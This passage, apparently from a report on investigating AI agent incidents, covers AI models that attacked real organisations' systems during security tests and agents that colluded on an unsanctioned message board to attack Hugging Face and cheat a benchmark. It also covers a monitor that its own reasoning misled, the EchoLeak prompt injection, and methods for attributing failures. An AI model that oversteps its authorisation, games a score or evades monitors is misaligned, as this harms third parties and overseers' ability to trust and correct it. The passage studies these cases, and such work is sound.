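A series of security tests in 2026 came closer to the comparison that the Kiro case lacks, because the investigators could give different models the same faulty set-up. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left the models connected, and they gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems.

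Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three such incidents and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the targets were simulated. Anthropic did criticise how far one model had gone. It also said it would make the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, in keeping with blameless post-mortems, in which engineers look for causes without assigning blame.

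In September, Anthropic revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had found a fourth incident, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but now recorded misaligned behaviour by the models as a second failure. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly even when this could do harm.

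The evidence for the second failure came partly from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the information available to them.

| Model | How it treated signs that the target was real | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Went ahead significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
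| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, then realised that it wasn't and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |

If the models had been deceived by the set-up, clearer evidence should have stopped them. Clues about authorisation helped a good deal with Opus 4.7. But making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, which is hard to reconcile with an honest misunderstanding. The reruns in the last row also suggest that it was luck that Anthropic's newest model had stopped by itself, a result Anthropic found somewhat encouraging in July.

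Investigators who have kept an agent's model and transcript can rerun the agent from the same point in an incident twenty times and see what it does. They can't do this with a human driver after a crash. A counterfactual judgement about an agent can therefore rest on an experiment instead of a reference driver model.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise and gave it to other models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The set-up error was the same for all three, so it can't explain the difference. In a separate test on ordinary coding and operations work, which is closer to what Kiro does, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates may not carry over to real systems.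 In the simulated exercise, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that it was a simulation.

Another case supports the revised reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody could attribute those actions to an accidental connection.

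### The model's own account as a narrative

Anthropic attributed its July mistake to relying too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that nothing around it was real. This written reasoning has much the same weakness as an operator's account of a crash.

One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the written reasoning was included and about 50% of the same actions when it was removed. Jang's language model had similarly misidentified who struck whom from robotaxi operators' narratives. In both cases, the physical or technical record was better evidence of what happened than the explanation attached to it.

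Anthropic was still investigating its own product and rated the seriousness of each model's behaviour subjectively. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

### What METR concluded about OpenAI's agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a security test with clear instructions about what counted as a valid solution. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and did it anyway, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

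The test also contributed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were accidentally made impossible to solve in the intended way. METR found that impossible tasks lead agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Someone classifying the incident on a form with one field for the cause could enter "faulty benchmark" and be partly right.

According to an experiment in Anthropic's September assessment, though, the impossible tasks weren't enough by themselves to cause the attack. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the situation, again with a task that no model could complete honestly. Eight Claude models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit scoring flaws did in 38% of runs. This suggests that training was an important part of the cause, although a competitor's simplified simulation can't establish what went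 wrong in OpenAI's models.

METR couldn't settle that either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The agreement did cover whether the benchmark had contributed, which METR discloses was included at OpenAI's request. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. But investigators can attribute an incident only to the causes they are allowed to examine, so a reader who saw the agents and the benchmark on the list of causes might wrongly infer that METR had cleared the safeguards.

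METR had around 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to record such incidents without having to choose whether the user or the AI was at fault. It adapts methods from aviation and other industries that treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, and it sorts those causes into three groups.

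System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague request, a misleading web page or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen badly, or carried out a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive" for convenience and don't assume that agents think as people do.

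Each group requires different evidence. The table applies the groups to the Kiro interruption, and its entries are possibilities to check, not findings.

| Group | Possible factor | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding let a deletion go ahead without a specific warning | Scaffolding logs, standing instructions, history of changes to the product |
| Contextual | The role had too many permissions, or the request was ambiguous | Access settings, the engineer's request, details of the tools |
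| Cognitive | Kiro failed to notice that customers were using the system, or noticed and deleted it regardless | The agent's written reasoning and its actions, with times |

Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools as a contextual factor, so Amazon's explanation would be only one part of the record.

The cognitive row is the hardest for outsiders to complete. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first might call for better labelling of where text comes from, and the second for different training. Microsoft fixed the problem, but nobody outside the company could check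 whether the fix addressed the cause.

They recommend that a report identify the exact model and its tools, and include logs with the private details removed. Developers would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. This is urgent because the logs may soon be deleted. Anthropic's default at the time was to keep them for 30 days, with longer storage for detected violations of its rules, and some business customers could arrange for no storage. The Kiro story became public about two months after the event. Unless someone had saved the records, a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence for the cognitive row by then, leaving the access settings as the only cause anyone could still prove.

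The scheme lacks a clear category for the part of Amazon's case that most needs one. Before the interruption, an engineer could let an agent change a live system without a second person's approval. This company practice doesn't fit neatly under the agent's design, the task or the agent's errors. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, and investigators of agent incidents would benefit from keeping them.

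### The decisive error

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. They usually study a team of AI agents, each with its own job, that has given a wrong answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem that most later studies adopt.

Each step in the log is one agent's action. An analyst takes a failed run and replaces one action with a correct one. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps change to follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the original action is a decisive error, identified by its agent and step. If several actions qualify, the analyst records the earliest.

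This is the but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, and that rule can determine who gets the blame. In an invented log, three agents have to repair a billing page without interrupting the service.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step have prevented the outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Labels the live system as a test copy | Yes, because the coder would have chosen another repair |
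| 2 | Coder | Proposes to delete and rebuild the "test copy" | There is no mistake to correct, given the label |
| 3 | Reviewer | Approves without checking the label | Yes, because a check would have revealed the live system |
| 4 | Coder | Deletes the system | There is no mistake to correct, given the approval |

Steps 1 and 3 are both decisive. Under the convention of Zhang and colleagues, the planner is responsible, while a coder following the last-failure rule would choose the reviewer. If the team had 50 outages like this one, the totals would show 50 planner errors and no reviewer errors, or the reverse, depending on the rule. The company might then retrain only one agent, even though fixing either would have prevented all 50 outages.

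The person who gave three agents permission to delete a live system wouldn't appear in either total, because that decision isn't a step in the log. The method can assign a failure only to agents whose actions are in the log. Recording a failure as "user error" creates the opposite problem, because it leaves out the software's part.

### How often models find the right step

To test automated attribution, Zhang and colleagues compiled Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. An algorithm generated most of the systems, each for a particular question, while one, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and produced much longer logs. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed these cases until they agreed.

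The experts judged what a correction would have achieved but didn't rerun the systems to check. Zhang and colleagues also say the experts chose the most serious mistake, which isn't always the earliest. The labels are therefore informed opinions about what would have happened, and a model that gives a different label isn't necessarily wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of asking a language model to find the error. Showing it the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. The model was best at naming the step where the error occurred when it went through the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Accuracy has improved a lot since then.

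| Method | Designed system: agent | Designed system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o shown the whole log (2025) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing (2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompting (2026) | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

The third row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Its method traces the wrong answer back through the steps that supplied its information, and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then asks the model, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether correcting that step would have rescued the run. The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*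 (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its percentages for the designed system are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to be based on 28 logs, and one more correct answer would add almost four percentage points.

The best of these methods misses the labelled step about half the time on short logs and about two-thirds of the time on long ones. Naming the right agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a log, and picking any of its steps identifies it.

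Zheng and colleagues suspect that models have more of the relevant information than is evident from their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models reading the logs. For one model, the classifier found the labelled step in 48% of the generated logs, while the model itself found it in at most 14% when asked. Because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, some of the gain may come from learning the experts' conventions, which nobody had taught the models.

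*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the low scores come mainly from insisting on one right answer. For the paper, three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about what the agents should have done. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Sampling models several times produced answers that covered many of the experts' different choices.

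Their alternative is to publish the share of experts who marked each step. In the billing example, the record might show that 100% marked the planner's label and 67% marked the reviewer's approval. An engineer would know to look at both, and an analyst who needed a single cause could still pick the step with the higher share and disclose that choice.

Single labels are still much easier to produce in bulk, particularly now that models can supply them. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs (51%), two of the three models agreed on another 346 (23%), and people settled the remaining 384 (26%). Unanimity is some evidence that a label is correct, but the three models may share a bias, such as blaming whichever agent made the most noticeable mistake.

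Errors in individual cases may matter less for totals. Zhang and colleagues found that all their methods, despite their poor accuracy, correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across many logs, but a consistent bias does not, and 500 logs with the same bias would only make the wrong total look more precise.

Some researchers also filter failures by fault before labelling them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs from its dataset that failed because of infrastructure errors rather than the agent's behaviour. This is sensible for a test of attribution methods, because anyone can spot a crashed connection. But if 40 of 100 failures came from infrastructure and 30 from an agent's bad planning, planning would account for 30% of all failures and 50% of those left after the filter.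 An analyst who regarded Kiro's broad permissions as an infrastructure error would also remove that run, including the agent's decision to delete the environment.
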